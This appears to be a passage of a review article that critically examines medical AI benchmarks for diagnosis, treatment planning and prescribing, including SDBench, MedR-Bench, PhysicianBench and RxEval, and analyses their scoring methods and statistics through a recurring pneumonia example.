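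The 2026 version deals with one of these objections. Doctors scored about 22% without references and about 36% with them, which is still far below GPT-5 on its own. On a second set of 325 emergency patients, MAI-DxO scored about 80% and doctors about 47%. The gap is narrower, as one would expect with less rare diseases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these cases on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, as closer in form to discharge summaries, so they may share the hindsight of notes that doctors write at the end of a stay. The results are good evidence that these systems beat a generalist working alone on rare and difficult cases, but they don't show how the systems would compare with a hospital's specialists.

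MAI-DxO's advantage over the model it runs on is mostly its lower cost. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models tested in 2025, with the largest gains for weaker ones. For o3, the 3.3-point gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but the reduction in cost was. For GPT-5, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, or about 13 of the 304 cases, and the average cost fell by nearly $3,000.

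Some of MAI-DxO's saving over o3 alone may come from telling only MAI-DxO that cost mattered. In 2025, o3 alone was prompted to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money. MAI-DxO had a panel member whose only job was to save money. Testing o3 alone with a sentence about cost added to its prompt would show how much of the saving came from this difference.

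GPT-5 on its own was also hardly more accurate than o3, at 78.9% against 78.6%, and it spent more. The two versions of the study may differ in other ways, but the benchmark could also be limiting how high strong models can score, perhaps because the judge is strict or because nobody could solve some cases from what the journal printed. GPT-5 was more than a year old by October 2026, and testing newer models would help show whether there is such a limit. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish anything about patient outcomes, which Microsoft hopes to begin studying at a Boston hospital.

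### Results that nobody ever measured

When a model orders a test that the real doctors didn't, SDBench's gatekeeper generates a realistic result without disclosing that it is made up. Nori and colleagues first tried replying "Not Available" but found that this hinted to models and doctors which requests were not leading toward the diagnosis.

A case described by 字母榜 shows how such a clue could work. A patient who had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own suggested a nerve disease, while MAI-DxO suggested scurvy and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C. If another model had ordered the levels of ten vitamins and only the vitamin C result had been available, it could have guessed that the real doctors had suspected scurvy.

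Invented results avoid that problem but may make the tests unrealistically accurate. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and a test is positive in 70% of people who have it and 20% of people who don't. A positive result raises the chance to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.16), or 47%. But 30% of people with the disease test negative, which lowers their estimated chance to about 9% even though they have it. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and is instructed to keep invented results consistent with the case, so it probably produces few of these false negatives. A model that orders many tests missing from the case record would then get more reliable evidence than real tests would provide.

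Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis. They didn't check whether invented results were wrong as often as real ones are. Reporting how many invented results each system received, and scoring separately the cases where it received none, would help show how much this matters.

### Scoring the questions themselves

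All these benchmarks judge a model's questions mainly by the diagnosis they lead to. In *DiagTrace* (November 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues try to score the questions directly. They tell the model the diagnosis at the start and ask it to recover the findings that led the real doctors to it, so a lucky guess can't make up for poor questions. For the woman with pneumonia, the model would have to request her temperature, chest examination, X-ray and so on.

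The cases come from 510 published case reports, averaging about 12 findings each. The model has 15 turns, and each request returns either one finding from the report or a reply that nothing is available. That reply can't reveal the diagnosis, because the model already has it.

Wang and colleagues compared four models, none among the newest or strongest, on 225 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 66.5% of the findings, Kimi K2.5 66.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 65.5% and GPT-4.1 mini 57.7%. Between a quarter and a third of the models' turns produced nothing. When a report included a physical examination, the models requested one in only 25% to 42% of cases. Hager and colleagues found something similar in 2024, though an examination is less useful to a model that already has the diagnosis.

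On 16 of the cases, the researchers also ran a fixed checklist that made the same requests in the same order for every patient. With equal numbers of turns, Kimi recovered 21 percentage points more of the findings than the checklist did, and Gemini 16 points more. Both leads were clearly different from zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5's lead of about 10 points and GPT-4.1 mini's lead of 2 points were not. Sixteen cases is a very small sample, but the comparison would suit any interactive benchmark, because a model that can't beat a fixed checklist isn't adapting its questions to the patient's answers.

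DiagTrace's weakness is that it scores a model against the path in the published report, so a model loses marks for taking a different sensible path. It also scores the order of requests against the order in which the article presents the findings. Two people compared two complete cases with the original articles and found discrepancies in this order in both cases, so the scores for the order of requests are less trustworthy than the scores for their content.

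## Testing treatment plans

A treatment plan is harder to score than a diagnosis, because a patient usually has one true diagnosis but several acceptable treatments. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, give this as the main reason few researchers have tested management. Two doctors given the same information about a patient may still make different decisions.

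The right treatment plan depends partly on the patient. A woman with pneumonia might refuse a hospital bed because she looks after her husband at home, and the best available plan could then be antibiotic tablets and a nurse's visit the next morning. The plan also depends on the place, since a rural clinic may have no CT scanner and only a few antibiotics. It changes with the response to treatment too. If the woman's fever hasn't fallen by the third day, her first antibiotic may no longer be a good choice. Written cases rarely mention a patient's duties at home or which drugs a clinic stocks, so a sensible plan can easily differ from the one in the answer key.

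### One plan, four standards

Suppose a model proposes to admit the woman, give oxygen, take blood cultures, start levofloxacin 750 mg intravenously every 48 hours, avoid ibuprofen and repeat her kidney tests. Her doctors gave ceftriaxone and azithromycin instead of levofloxacin. Whether the model's plan is good depends on the standard used to judge it.

| Standard | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|
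| Agreement with the treatment she received | Fails, because the antibiotic is different |
| Agreement with a guideline | Passes under US guidance, which accepts levofloxacin alone for most patients admitted with pneumonia. Probably fails under UK guidance, which keeps it for severe cases in people who can't take penicillin |
| Expert raters | Probably passes, though a specialist who worries about levofloxacin's side effects might mark it down |
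| Completed actions | Fails if the model wrote the plan but never ordered the antibiotic |

Benchmark designers have used all four standards, sometimes in combination, and report all the results as "treatment planning". This is one reason published scores range from close to zero to over 90%.

### Agreement with the treatment on record

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedR-Bench, a benchmark based on what the patients' doctors did. It has 1,453 cases from published reports, 957 for testing diagnosis and 496 for testing treatment. It separately scores a model's advice on examinations (mostly blood tests and scans), diagnosis and treatment. The paper tested five models from late 2024 and early 2025: o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Baichuan-M1, a 14-billion-parameter medical model.

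| Stage | What the model has | Measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | The case without test results | Recall of the tests in the report | 43.6% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Examinations | The same | Precision | 41.8% (Baichuan-M1) |
| Diagnosis | The case and the results of one round of requests | Match with the report | 71.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Diagnosis | The case and all the results | Match with the report | 89.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
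| Treatment | The case, all the results and the correct diagnosis | Match with the report, after a web search | 30.7% (Baichuan-M1) |

DeepSeek-R1 requested fewer than half of the recorded tests and still made the right diagnosis in 72% of cases. Many of those tests therefore can't have been essential. With up to five rounds of requests, its accuracy rose to 76%, but it requested no more of the recorded tests. Models often requested results they already had.

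Scores drop from diagnosis to treatment even though the treatment task includes the correct diagnosis. The scoring method may explain part of the drop. GPT-4o judged each plan right or wrong using both the published plan and web search results, because a disease can have several treatments. In principle, a reasonable alternative could be marked right. But the published plans come from case reports, and journals have more reason to publish an unusual treatment than a standard one, so a model that recommends standard care could still be marked wrong.

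Qiu and colleagues also scored the reasoning behind the plans. For most models, more than 95% of the reasoning steps agreed with medical sources. A bad plan can rest on true statements, so this doesn't show that the 70% of plans that failed were acceptable. But it is a reason to have doctors review a sample of them to find out how many were. Human reviewers found 90% to 99% of GPT-4o's verdicts on samples of reasoning steps accurate, but that check didn't cover whole plans.

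Scores on rare diseases were a few points lower. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 27.3%, compared with 30.5% on all treatment cases. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the models' knowledge of treatments, but with only 165 rare cases, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

*GSEM* (2026), a system that stores experience from earlier cases, scored 94.59% on MedR-Bench treatment, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Clinical Reasoning benchmarks and papers with code*, a list of benchmark results. That is three times the best score of 2025. However, no whole number of correct answers out of 496 gives 94.59% (469 gives 94.56% and 470 gives 94.76%), so the figure probably comes from a subset of the cases. The judge may also have been different. The two scores can't show how much treatment planning has improved until someone runs old and new models under the same conditions.

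ClinicalMC, with 1,275 Chinese and 5,804 English patients, scores a plan by its overlap with the answer key instead of passing or failing it as a whole. No model's first plan overlapped the key by more than 13.2% on the English cases or 7.8% on the Chinese ones. Sensible actions that are missing from the key lower the score, just as errors do. If the key for the woman with pneumonia lists oxygen, blood cultures and an antibiotic, and a model includes those three among twelve sensible actions, the overlap is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%.

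The source records lacked an initial treatment plan, so Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference plan from the diagnosis, the test results and the patient's main complaint. Medical students and doctors then reviewed the cases. A low overlap therefore means that the tested model disagreed with a GPT-4o plan that passed review, which is weak evidence that the tested model's plan is wrong.

Hou and colleagues compare the models' scores with that of one medical student, who answered 100 cases and scored 83% on the English first plans. Two doctors writing plans independently would rarely share that many items, so the figure is hard to accept as an estimate of what people achieve on this task.

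### Changing the plan as the patient changes

ClinicalMC is more useful for testing treatment decisions after the first plan. In each later round, the model receives the patient's new complaint and examination, recommends tests, reassesses the patient and revises the treatment. Most models' treatment scores were lower in these rounds than for the first plan. On the English cases, GPT-5-mini's overlap with the answer key fell from 13.2% to 4.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 10.9% to 5.7%. Llama's reassessments of the patient overlapped the key by 70%, so it was apparently much better at judging the patient's progress than at matching the doctors' treatment.

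Hou and colleagues attribute the fall to longer histories, in which repeated tests and treatments make it harder to see what the patient needs now. A change in the answer key could also contribute. GPT-4o wrote the first plans in the key from scratch, but the later ones come from the original account of the patient's treatment, which may describe a day's care in a few words. A model that writes equally long plans in every round would then lose marks in the later ones.

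Hou and colleagues removed patients who died and case reports in which the patient didn't improve, which limits what ClinicalMC's later rounds can test. Doctors revise treatment most urgently when it is failing, and they sometimes have to give up on a cure and concentrate on comfort. The benchmark can't show whether a model would recognise when to make that change, because all of its patients were recovering.

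In the main test, a model continues from the correct earlier answers even when its own were wrong. Hou and colleagues also ran 100 cases in each language in which a model had to continue from its own answers, and an error invalidated everything after it. Average scores fell by 9 to 14 points for the three models tested on the English cases, but rose by 1 to 4 points for three other models tested on the Chinese cases, even though this rule should only lower scores. The rise could be explained if the researchers dropped the invalid answers instead of scoring them as zero, because the remaining cases would be easier.

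Palepu and colleagues tested changes to treatment plans in conversation. Their system, AMIE, has two parts built on Google's Gemini models. One part chats with the patient, and the other reads clinical guidelines and writes the plan, which the first part uses in the conversation. AMIE also keeps a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and the current plan between visits.

The test adapts the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which medical students interview actors playing patients and examiners score the students on a fixed list of criteria. It used 100 scenarios in five specialties, each with three text-chat visits at least a day apart and new information emerging over the visits. The actors went through every scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. Unlike ClinicalMC,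 this format lets patients react to the plan, so they can tell the model that they dislike a drug or never took it.

### Asking experts to rate the plan

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (*Nature*, June 2026), specialists rated AMIE's management as non-inferior to the doctors', meaning not meaningfully worse. They rated its treatments and tests as more precise and its plans as closer to clinical guidelines. Nature Asia (2026) reports the same main findings.

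Expert raters can approve a good plan that nobody thought of in advance, which is useful when a patient has several acceptable treatments. But their ratings are harder to reproduce than a comparison with an answer key, and when a study compares a model with doctors, the result also depends on which doctors took part. A referee who is a physician raises this problem in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* study. After reading some of the conversations, the referee thought that a doctor in a rheumatoid arthritis scenario had jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions, while the doctor in another scenario behaved as the referee would expect. The referee also tried AMIE and found that it was slow and, like a student, asked many questions instead of a few discerning ones.

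Another referee asked about the statistics. In the submitted version, AMIE gave appropriate follow-up recommendations 100% of the time and the doctors 98% of the time, with a p-value below 0.001. If each of the 100 scenarios had supplied one pair of ratings, two disagreements in AMIE's favour would give a p-value of 0.5. A p-value below 0.001 requires at least 11 disagreements, all in the same direction, so the analysis must have counted several hundred ratings. These all came from the same 100 scenarios, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. A 2-point lead would hardly matter to patients anyway, and a criterion that nearly everyone meets doesn't help in choosing between systems.

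Expert ratings in ClinicalMC were lenient too. Doctors with more than ten years' experience gave DeepSeek-V3.2 9.0 out of 10 for its decisions on a sample of English cases, while its first treatment plans overlapped the answer key by only 11%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the rating also covers diagnostic reasoning. But Asclepius-Llama2 13B, an older medical model, got 6.0 even though it almost never chose the right department and found none of the tests in the key, so raters need a scale on which a useless plan scores close to zero. Every model also got full marks for safety on the English cases.

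*ResidencyRL* (2026) repeats the AMIE test with 120 scenarios, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the rater instead of specialists, whose time is expensive. Each system is scored on 60 criteria, of which 21 concern management reasoning, guidelines, precise treatment and memory between visits, and 27 concern communication and clinical skills. A system could therefore raise its overall average a lot without choosing better treatments, so the separate category scores are more informative.

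### Making the model carry out the plan

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also order the drugs and tests that a treatment plan calls for. Each model had 14 tools for searching a patient's record, prescribing drugs, ordering tests and referrals, booking appointments and saving notes. The records come from real Stanford patients, with details altered for privacy, and are stored on an isolated server where a wrong order can't harm anyone.

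The 100 tasks are based on eConsults in 21 specialties and require an average of 27 tool calls each. Eleven doctors reviewed the tasks and their answer keys. Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all. For some, a script checks the record for an order, such as a statin in the right dose range. For others, it compares a number in the model's notes, such as a stroke risk score, with the correct value. A language model grades clinical reasoning and documentation against a rubric that can include agreement with guidelines. The tested model completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

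| Model (spring 2026) | All tasks | Diagnosis and interpretation | Treatment planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 43.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 41.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 35.9% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

Treatment planning was the weakest of the four task types for 8 of the 12 models tested. There were only 27 planning tasks and 13 diagnosis tasks, so the size of each model's gap between the two is uncertain, but the pattern agrees with MedR-Bench, which used different cases and much older models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, so 46.3% is a spring 2026 result and may already be well below what the best models can do.

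As with exact match, the share of tasks completed can be much lower than the share of checkpoints passed. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks. Tasks had 6.7 checkpoints on average, so if errors were independent, a model would get that result by passing about 89% of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. They more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 was also unreliable, completing only 28% of the tasks in all three of its runs.

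About half of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. That conclusion also depends on the share of all checkpoints that test reasoning. If that share is also about half, models fail reasoning checkpoints no more often than other checkpoints.

The most common failure in carrying out actions was a plan that named the right action without a matching order in the record. In one case, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol, had worsening symptoms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered it. A grader who read only the plan would give credit for the referral, but the script that searched the record found no order. The omission matters little if a doctor reads the plan and places the orders, but if the model works alone, the patient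 is never referred.

Her plan also contained a medical error. Her adrenal glands were getting too little stimulation from the pituitary gland, but Claude Opus 4.6 decided that the glands themselves had failed, because her renin, a hormone involved in blood pressure, was high. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces the salt-controlling hormone aldosterone. But the record showed that her aldosterone wasn't low and that she was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin. Fludrocortisone could have raised her blood pressure and caused fluid overload. A rater would need to check the laboratory results to notice this error in a fluent plan, which is a good reason to give raters the record as well.

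### Guidelines as a standard

Guidelines may help graders settle disagreements between doctors because they are public, draw on more evidence than any one doctor's experience, and let a grader quote the passage that a plan breaks. But they differ between countries, as the levofloxacin example shows. Palepu and colleagues based their scenarios on British guidance, while the 21 doctors worked in Canada and India. A referee asked whether the doctors would have done better against their local guidelines. AMIE was designed to retrieve and cite clinical guidelines, so its lead on this criterion partly reflects that design. Following British guidance is useful in Britain, but AMIE's lead doesn't mean that the doctors' plans were worse for patients in their own countries.

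Patients with several diseases are a harder problem because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. Palepu and colleagues note that such a patient may need at least one guideline per condition. AMIE searches a collection of 627 documents and reads about six of them at once, so it may notice when they conflict. The benchmark's answer key must still specify which advice takes priority.

Suppose the woman with pneumonia also has diabetes, and her big toe becomes red and painful on her third day in hospital. She has gout, for which guidelines offer three main treatments: an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, colchicine or a steroid. Kidney guidelines advise against the painkiller. Colchicine needs caution with kidneys as weak as hers, and can be dangerous with clarithromycin, an antibiotic a British hospital might have given her for the pneumonia. A steroid will raise her blood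 sugar. A grader using only the gout guideline would accept all three treatments, but a grader who rejected every plan that departed from any guideline might accept none of them.

A short course of steroids with extra blood sugar checks is probably the best choice for this patient, but a cautious dose of colchicine may also be reasonable if she isn't taking clarithromycin. A good answer key would accept both, reject ibuprofen, and require the precaution that goes with each drug. It would also need to credit justified departures from guidelines. Otherwise a model could score well by applying each guideline separately, even though the patient would get the combined side effects.

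## Testing medication choice and dosing

When a treatment plan includes an antibiotic, someone still has to choose the drug, set the dose and check that it won't harm the patient. These are different skills, and most medication benchmarks test only one or two of them.

| Task | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | Levofloxacin, because of her penicillin allergy |
| Setting the dose and route | 750 mg intravenously every 48 hours, because of her weak kidneys |
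| Spotting a contraindication (a reason this patient shouldn't have the drug) or an interaction between drugs | Noticing that she already takes amiodarone, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, as levofloxacin can |
| Reviewing someone else's prescription | Noticing that a colleague ordered levofloxacin every 24 hours |
| Recognising that information is missing | Asking for a kidney test before setting the interval |

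Checking a prescription, writing one and recognising that information is missing are different tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. When a model checks a prescription, the drug is given, and being asked to check it is a hint that something may be wrong. A model writing a prescription has to choose the drug without that hint. Recognising that information is missing means declining to answer, which multiple-choice exams rarely reward.

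### Predicting the drugs for a whole hospital stay

Older tests of medication software used hospital records reduced to codes. According to *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a program received the codes for a patient's diagnoses and procedures and had to predict every class of drug the hospital gave during the stay. The classes came from the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) system, which sorts drugs into broad groups and then narrower ones.

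This design has several faults. For the woman with pneumonia, the program would receive a code for kidney disease but not its severity. It would also have to predict all her drugs at once. If her doctors replaced a failing antibiotic on the third day, the answer key would contain both antibiotics, as if she had needed them together. Drug orders change a great deal during a stay; in MIMIC-IV, the drugs ordered at two different moments of the same stay overlap by only 5% on average.

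The classes are also too broad to capture some dangerous errors. Heparin and enoxaparin both prevent blood clots, and both belong to class B01A. But the kidneys clear enoxaparin, so in kidney failure it can build up and cause bleeding, and heparin is usually safer. A program that picked the wrong one would still get full marks. The codes also leave out dose and route. Methotrexate, for example, treats rheumatoid arthritis in low doses by mouth and cancer in high doses into a vein.

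CliBench, by Ma and colleagues, corrects some of these faults. Models read the written record instead of codes and predict only the first batch of drugs after admission, about 18 per patient. Ma and colleagues left out later batches because those depend on the results of earlier treatment, and the record contains only the results of what the doctors did.

CliBench scores the answers at four levels of the ATC system, down to the chemical subgroup. That is still too coarse for the kidney example, because heparin and enoxaparin are in the same subgroup. Levofloxacin and ciprofloxacin also share a subgroup, although ciprofloxacin works poorly against the most common cause of bacterial pneumonia. CliBench also doesn't score doses.

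### RxEval

Chen and colleagues published RxEval in May 2026 to test models on single prescribing decisions. Each question covers one moment in the MIMIC-IV hospital records when a doctor ordered drugs. The model receives the patient's history, allergies and home drugs, followed by a timeline of test results, scans, procedures and earlier orders up to that moment. It then selects from a list of orders, each with a drug, a dose and a route. Because the timeline shows what really happened before each decision, the questions can cover late decisions as well as early ones. RxEval excludes moments when doctors only continued home drugs or placed routine orders, such as vitamins.

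A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series creates the wrong options by altering the reasoning behind the right prescription. It first writes out, step by step, why the patient needed each drug, and another check confirms that every cited fact is in the record. The model then drops or changes one step and prescribes accordingly. In the paper's example, a patient has pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and kidney failure, and the right drug is levofloxacin. If the reasoning leaves out the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate would be a natural choice, so it becomes a wrong option.

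A final check rejects wrong options that anyone could rule out without reading the record. Nitrofurantoin, one of the choices in the exam version of the pneumonia case, would fail this check because it doesn't treat pneumonia in any patient. The check makes RxEval's options better than a typical exam's.

A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options, from 19 prescribing moments, and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, three debatable and none appropriate. That is a good result for single options, but each question has five wrong options. If 3.2% of wrong options are debatable, about 15% of questions (1 − 0.968⁵) contain at least one, and a model that selects a debatable option can't get the question fully right.

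The finished benchmark has 1,547 questions about 584 patients and 969 drugs. A question has seven options on average, two of them right, and the model isn't told how many to select. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, including these:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4 | 69.0 | 71.8 | 48.7% |
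| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 | 71.5 | 45.2 | 1.4% |
| Random selection | 26.7 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 1.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 and an exact match of 46.1%. The paper's abstract gives that as the best exact match, but two OpenAI models scored higher. Gemini found more of the right drugs, while GPT-5 selected fewer wrong ones, which helps most when there is only one right answer. GPT-5 got 69.2% of those questions right, and its overall score implies that it got only about 24% right on questions with several right answers.

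All eight commercial models in the study scored above 89% on MedQA, while their F1 scores on RxEval ranged from 58.9 (GPT-4o) to 77.1. The two measures aren't comparable, but the spread in F1 scores shows that RxEval still separates models that MedQA no longer does.

Chen and colleagues also compared three medically trained models with general versions built from the same base, and found gains of 1 to 2 points in F1. They call this negligible, but the exact match rate was 16.7% for MedGemma 27B, compared with 9.8% for Gemma 3 27B. Medical training may have helped more with complete answers than the F1 scores indicate.

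Some of the errors contradicted facts stated in the record, as when GPT-5.4 selected enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Avoiding others required an inference. For example, GPT-5.4 selected intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose high creatinine indicated that the kidneys were failing.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models overlooked allergies or lacked the knowledge to account for them. They took 137 answers in which Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash had selected a drug on the patient's allergy list, then repeated the list at the end of the prompt. The models avoided the error in 117 cases, so a lack of knowledge evidently didn't cause most of these errors. A control that repeated some other text would show how many answers change after any alteration to the prompt. The result covers only two fast, cheap models, but it suggests that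 repeating the allergy list is an easy precaution for anyone building a prescribing tool.

### What RxEval's scores leave out

Suppose that the woman with pneumonia should get two drugs from the list, levofloxacin for the infection and paracetamol for the fever.

| Drugs selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levofloxacin, paracetamol | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
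| Levofloxacin, paracetamol, a mild laxative | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Levofloxacin, paracetamol, amoxicillin-clavulanate | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Levofloxacin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |

The answer with the unnecessary laxative and the one with amoxicillin, which could kill her, both get an F1 of 0.80 and an exact match of zero. The amoxicillin answer also scores higher than the last one, which only leaves her with a fever. Neither measure weights errors by severity, which is needed to tell these answers apart.

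RxEval also tests doses less than its format suggests. The instructions for writing wrong options forbid reusing a correct drug, so a model never has to choose between 750 mg and 1,500 mg of levofloxacin. It can ignore every dose on the list and still get full marks. The orders also don't include dosing frequency.

Chen and colleagues give the model a list of options because free-text answers are hard to grade. Drugs have several names, and a patient with heart failure might do equally well on metoprolol or carvedilol. Listing the options solves both problems, but the model doesn't have to name a drug unprompted. The test also can't detect when the model would have prescribed a dangerous drug that isn't on the list.

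Models may also be able to infer part of the answer from the options. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that had happened since admission, GPT-5-mini's F1 fell from 71.3 to 63.9, still above GPT-4o's score with the full record. Removing the patient's background instead lowered it to 62.9. The model uses both parts of the record, but it keeps most of its score with only one. Removing both would show how well it can score from the list of drugs alone. GPT-5 models may have a further advantage, because models from the same series wrote the wrong options. The GPT-5 models did have the highest precision, but that may be because they are more cautious.

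The hospital's order may also have been wrong. Chen and colleagues discarded a prescribing moment if a language model couldn't justify the orders from the record. This probably removed some mistakes, along with some good decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down. But the physician reviewed only the wrong options. A similar review of the recorded orders would show how often a model loses marks for disagreeing with a poor decision.

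### Choosing a safe drug

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *RxSafeBench* to test whether models avoid contraindications and drug interactions. They collected drug information from medical websites and used a language model to write 2,443 consultations. In 1,063, the patient has a condition that rules out a drug, and in 1,380, the patient takes a drug that interacts with another. The model being tested reads the conversation and chooses among a drug unrelated to the complaint, one that treats it but is risky for this patient, and one that treats it safely.

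DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 59.3% on contraindications and 38.1% on interactions. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the other seven models, including GPT-4, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all scored below that on interactions. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

Scores below chance are strange even for old models, because a model that ruled out the irrelevant drug and guessed between the other two would get 50%. A model that scores below chance must favour a wrong option, most likely the risky drug. That drug may be the usual treatment for the complaint, so a model that overlooks the patient's other drugs would tend to choose it.

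Errors in the answer key are another possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues counted every drug listed for the complaint as safe if its entry didn't mention the risk in question. But an entry can be incomplete, and a drug without that risk may have a different one or be a poor treatment. GPT-4, one of the models tested, also scored the cases for realism and correctness. On contraindications, Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.6%, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.0%. With over a thousand cases, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger model from the same family would normally know more about drugs, so its lower score is a reason to have pharmacists check the key.

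### Judging and reviewing a prescription

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can judge a prescription as safe or unsafe. Claude wrote its 5,001 scenarios, which cover 87 common drugs, from published drug information. Each includes a patient profile with 20 fields, such as allergies, kidney function and current drugs. About half of the safe cases look risky. Five medical students reviewed roughly 10% of the scenarios and agreed closely on the verdicts.

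Without extra training, Qwen3 14B was right in 84.1% of cases. But Khosravi and colleagues found that removing the patient profile hardly changed the accuracy of untrained models, although it should make a test of personalised safety much harder. These models must therefore have based their verdicts largely on the drug and the wording of the case. Models trained with the profiles scored 12 to 20 points higher than identical models trained without them, so the profiles do contain useful information that the untrained models mostly failed to use.

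False alarms matter as much as missed dangers in this task, because pharmacists would soon stop reading alarms that were mostly wrong. Llama 3.3 70B caught 88.1% of the unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 33.4% of the safe ones. Slightly more than half of the benchmark's prescriptions are unsafe. In a pharmacy where only 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions were unsafe, the same model would raise about 345 alarms for every 1,000, and about 18 of those would be correct.

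Reviewers also have to say what is wrong with a prescription and how to fix it. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduced RxBench, which covers 14 types of prescription error, from wrong doses and duplicate drugs to a missing allergy test. Its questions come from Chinese training textbooks for clinical pharmacists; 1,150 have one right option, 230 have several and 879 require short answers. The 18 models tested date mostly from November 2024 to May 2025.

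Twenty-seven pharmacists from three hospitals took a 100-question version.

| Format | Questions | Pharmacists, average by rank | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right option, accuracy | 51 | 83.3–90.2% | 94.1% (Grok 4) |
| Several right options, exact match | 10 | 20.0–23.3% | 80.0% (Qwen3 235B) |
| Short answer, score out of 1 | 39 | 0.245–0.322 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed pharmacists. On questions with one right option, Grok 4 answered about two more correctly than the most senior pharmacists. The gap is much larger on questions with several right options, but the test has only ten of these. The pharmacists' F1 on them was between 0.74 and 0.77, so they usually chose most of the right options but missed one or added a wrong one. They also had only two hours for the test, an average of 72 seconds per question, and couldn't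 look anything up. Pharmacists at work have drug references and often specialise in one area of medicine. The comparison supports using these models as a second check on routine prescriptions, but it doesn't show that they review prescriptions better than pharmacists do in a hospital.

Low scores on the short-answer questions partly reflect the scoring method. An answer gets zero if it puts the error in the wrong category, even if its recommendation is correct. Suppose a doctor orders levofloxacin every 24 hours for the woman with pneumonia. A reviewer could reasonably call that an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or, because of her kidney function, an "unsuitable patient population". If the answer key lists only one category, a reviewer who chooses the other gets zero even after recommending the right interval.

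Learning the textbooks' categories may therefore raise a model's score considerably. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on about 2,500 short-answer cases, and its score rose by nearly 30%, putting it ahead of every general model tested. The training and test questions both came from pharmacists' textbooks, so testing the model on prescriptions from a working pharmacy would show how much of the gain came from reviewing prescriptions better.

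### When the right answer is "it depends"

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect missing information in *Can I Take Another Dose?* Their benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. The right answer is "yes" for 74 of them, "no" for 114 and "ambiguous" for 42. In one ambiguous question, a person asks whether to take another 500 mg of paracetamol because the first 500 mg didn't work, but doesn't say when they took the first dose, so nobody can check the interval. Two people independently classified the questions using US product labels and agreed on 222.

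| Model | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Always answering "no" | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |

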